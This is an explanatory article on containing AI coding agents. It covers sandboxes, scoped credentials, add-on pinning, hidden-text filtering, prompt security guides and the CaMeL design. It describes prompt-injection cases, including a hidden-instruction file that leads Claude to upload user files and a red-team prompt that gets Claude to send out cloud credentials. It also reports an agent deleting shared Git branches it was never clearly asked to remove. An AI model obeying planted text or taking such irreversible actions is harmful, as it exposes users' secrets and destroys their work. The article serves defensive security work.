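Approving an internet domain may allow more than the developer expects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that had to be allowed to contact Anthropic's service. An outside researcher showed that a file containing hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address. Anthropic now rejects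 requests from the virtual machine that use any key other than the user's. A developer who approves all of github.com takes a similar risk, since anyone can have an account there.

Sandboxes also break some ordinary tools. Docker, which many projects use to run databases for their tests, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it. Developers can exempt commands from the sandbox, but those commands run with the developer's full access. Virtual machines have a different drawback for companies, whose security software usually can't monitor what happens inside them.

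In return, developers see fewer approval prompts, because the agent doesn't need permission for actions confined to the sandbox. Anthropic measured 84% fewer prompts in its internal use.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A sandbox can't prevent misuse of a credential the task requires, so the credential should grant only the access the task needs.

Anthropic applies this idea to Git in the web version of Claude Code. The real GitHub credential stays outside the agent's environment, and the agent has a limited substitute that works only with Anthropic's relay. The relay checks each request, for example that the agent is pushing to the right branch, then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

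The local sandbox can do something similar by giving commands a placeholder instead of a key. When a command contacts an approved service, a relay outside the sandbox swaps in the real key. If a hostile test copies the placeholder, the copy is useless elsewhere. The test could still send requests to the approved service during the session, so the real key should also have narrow permissions.

Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them, but they don't prevent immediate use, as happened with the token in the Nx case. A token that couldn't publish releases might have prevented that attack. The drawback of narrower permissions is mostly administrative work, because someone has to work out what each task needs, and the agent fails if they leave something out.

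### Pinned add-ons and extension allowlists

Pinning an add-on stops an attacker with a stolen publishing account from sending a new malicious version straight to a developer's machine, provided the software checks the pin. Plugin4Shell showed that several agents did not check it. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody approves the update.

Pinning and signatures cover an add-on's code but not the text it later fetches. Anthropic points out that an audited GitHub connector can still deliver a poisoned README to the model.

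Companies can also restrict which extensions employees install, using a VS Code setting that allows only listed publishers, extensions or versions. A list of trusted publishers would block most counterfeit extensions, but it would have allowed the malicious version of Nx Console, which came through the real publisher's account. Approving individual versions would have blocked it, but the company would have to review every update.

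Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, proposes that the more an add-on can do, the more certain a company should be of exactly what it is installing, how it arrives and how quickly the company can withdraw it. By this rule, an editor extension that can read source code needs much stricter control than a documentation template. Brandes makes an argument about how institutions behave and does not test whether the rule prevents attacks.

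### Filtering hidden text

Attackers can hide instructions in HTML comments or invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. Software can remove this text before the model reads it or reveal it to the person. GitHub removes HTML comments from the input to its Copilot cloud agent, and since May 2025 its website has displayed a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

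A filter of this kind ensures that the agent and the reviewer see the same text. It does not stop hostile instructions in visible text, such as the issue title that started the Cline attack. It can also remove text that people need, such as markers that projects include for their own agents or the invisible characters that some scripts and emoji depend on.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate check scans tool output for apparent attempts to redirect the agent, hidden or not, and adds a warning before the model reads the output. The suspicious text remains, so the defence works only if the check detects the attack and the model acts on the warning.

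### Security rules in the prompt

A developer can also try to make the model more cautious. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn known attacks into a security guide of about 2,400 tokens, which they placed in the system prompt at the start of each session. This method doesn't need a second model to check the agent's actions.

Wu and colleagues tested six models on RedCode, a collection of harmful tasks for coding agents. Without a defence, the agents carried out the harmful action in 67.4% of cases. A general guide covering every type of attack lowered this to 43.6%, and Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, lowered it to 42.7%. Guides written for a single type of attack lowered it to 14.5%, but a developer would have to know in advance which type to expect. When the researchers disguised the requests with invented roles and scenarios, the general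 guide did worse than the filter.

The requests in these tests were themselves harmful, so the study measures whether agents refuse harmful work, not whether they ignore instructions planted in a file. The closest evidence on planted code comes from CIPR, where explicit security rules produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks.

With the general guide, the models refused only about 0.1% of 731 legitimate programming tasks, but Wu and colleagues counted refusals in a single reply and did not check whether the agents could finish the work. With one version of the guide, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful requests, but it failed at nearly all the others after trying to carry them out. The guide might also make models fail at legitimate tasks without refusing them.

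### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a system that limits what hostile text can do without relying on a model to recognise it. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as an email address, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. Hostile text can't add a step to the program. It might still supply a false address, but the rules can forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted source.

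On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a small loss for a defence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

CaMeL would probably limit a coding agent more than an assistant that handles office tasks. An assistant can plan how to forward an invoice before reading it, but a coding agent often has to read the project to learn how to run its tests, then read the errors to decide what to do next. A plan written without that text would be too rigid for much of the work. CaMeL controls which tools the agent calls but not what a hostile test file does once it is running, so the agent would still need a sandbox.

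### Damage without an attacker

Agents also cause harm by mistake, even when nobody has planted text to mislead them. Anthropic's incident log describes a case in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted Git branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own machine.

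A file sandbox would not have stopped the agent from deleting the branches, because they were on another computer and the agent had permission to delete them. A credential without that permission would have prevented the deletion. Auto mode's classifier should block such a request because it is too vague to justify an irreversible action.

*Claude Code Sandboxing*, an article by the consultancy Develeap, describes a developer who asked Claude to organise the packages in an old repository. The developer approved a clean-up command without noticing that it also covered the entire home folder, and the command erased documents, downloads and saved passwords. The approval prompt did not prevent the deletion, but a sandbox could have confined it to the project.

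Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user did not explicitly request appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Strict limits and impatient users

One view is that security must depend mainly on limits outside the model, because any model will sometimes make the wrong choice. Anthropic's strongest evidence for this is an exercise in February 2026, in which one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a classifier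 that checks for departures from the user's wishes would not have flagged it, and only a limit on file or network access would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

The opposing view is that developers will turn off any protection that slows them down. OpenAI says this about automatic code review, writing that a "slow, noisy, or cumbersome" system "will be bypassed". Claude Code's figures on skipped prompts support this view, as does the experience of Gusto, a payroll software company. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

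The two views conflict less than they seem to. Most of the evidence about impatience concerns prompts, and a sandbox removes most of the need for them. The more serious problem for the first view is that developers might abandon a sandbox that broke their tools, and the figures don't show how many would. OpenAI tries to satisfy both views in its own use of Codex. Employees must run it in a sandbox, the network policy allows the destinations they normally need, and Auto-review handles many of the remaining requests.

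### "Run the tests" with limits in place

Suppose the developer from the first section again clones an unfamiliar project and types "run the tests". One test file contains code that looks for SSH keys and sends them to an attacker.

| Limit | Effect on this request | Does it still help if the model is deceived? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Shows the test command but not the hostile code | Only if the developer notices an unrelated command |
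| Classifier | Probably allows the command, because the user asked for it | Often, if the agent tries something the user did not ask for |
| Workspace trust | Stops automatic tasks until the developer trusts the folder | No, once the developer has trusted the folder |
| Hidden-text filter | Has no effect on code in a test file | No, once hostile text has reached the model |
| Pinned packages | Keep out newer malicious versions, but not the project's own tests | Yes, if the agent cannot change the pins |
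| Network sandbox | Stops the test from contacting the attacker's server | Yes |
| File sandbox | Hides the keys, if the developer has blocked access to them | Yes |
| Narrow credentials | Leave less for the code to steal | Yes |

As in CIPR, this attack can work without deceiving the model. Auto mode's classifier is unlikely to block it, because by default the classifier treats the developer's working repository as trusted and doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read.

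The limits that still help are those that restrict the running process or reduce what it can find. They work best if the developer separates installing packages from running tests. Installation needs access to a registry, but many test suites need no internet access, so the developer can allow the registry during installation and turn the network off for the tests. Tests that depend on an outside service would need an exception.

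A sandbox has to let the agent edit the project, so hostile code, or an agent acting on hostile text, could add a backdoor to a source file. The backdoor would leave the sandbox when the developer ran the program elsewhere or published it. No limit in the table reliably prevents this, so someone has to review the changes before they leave the sandbox.
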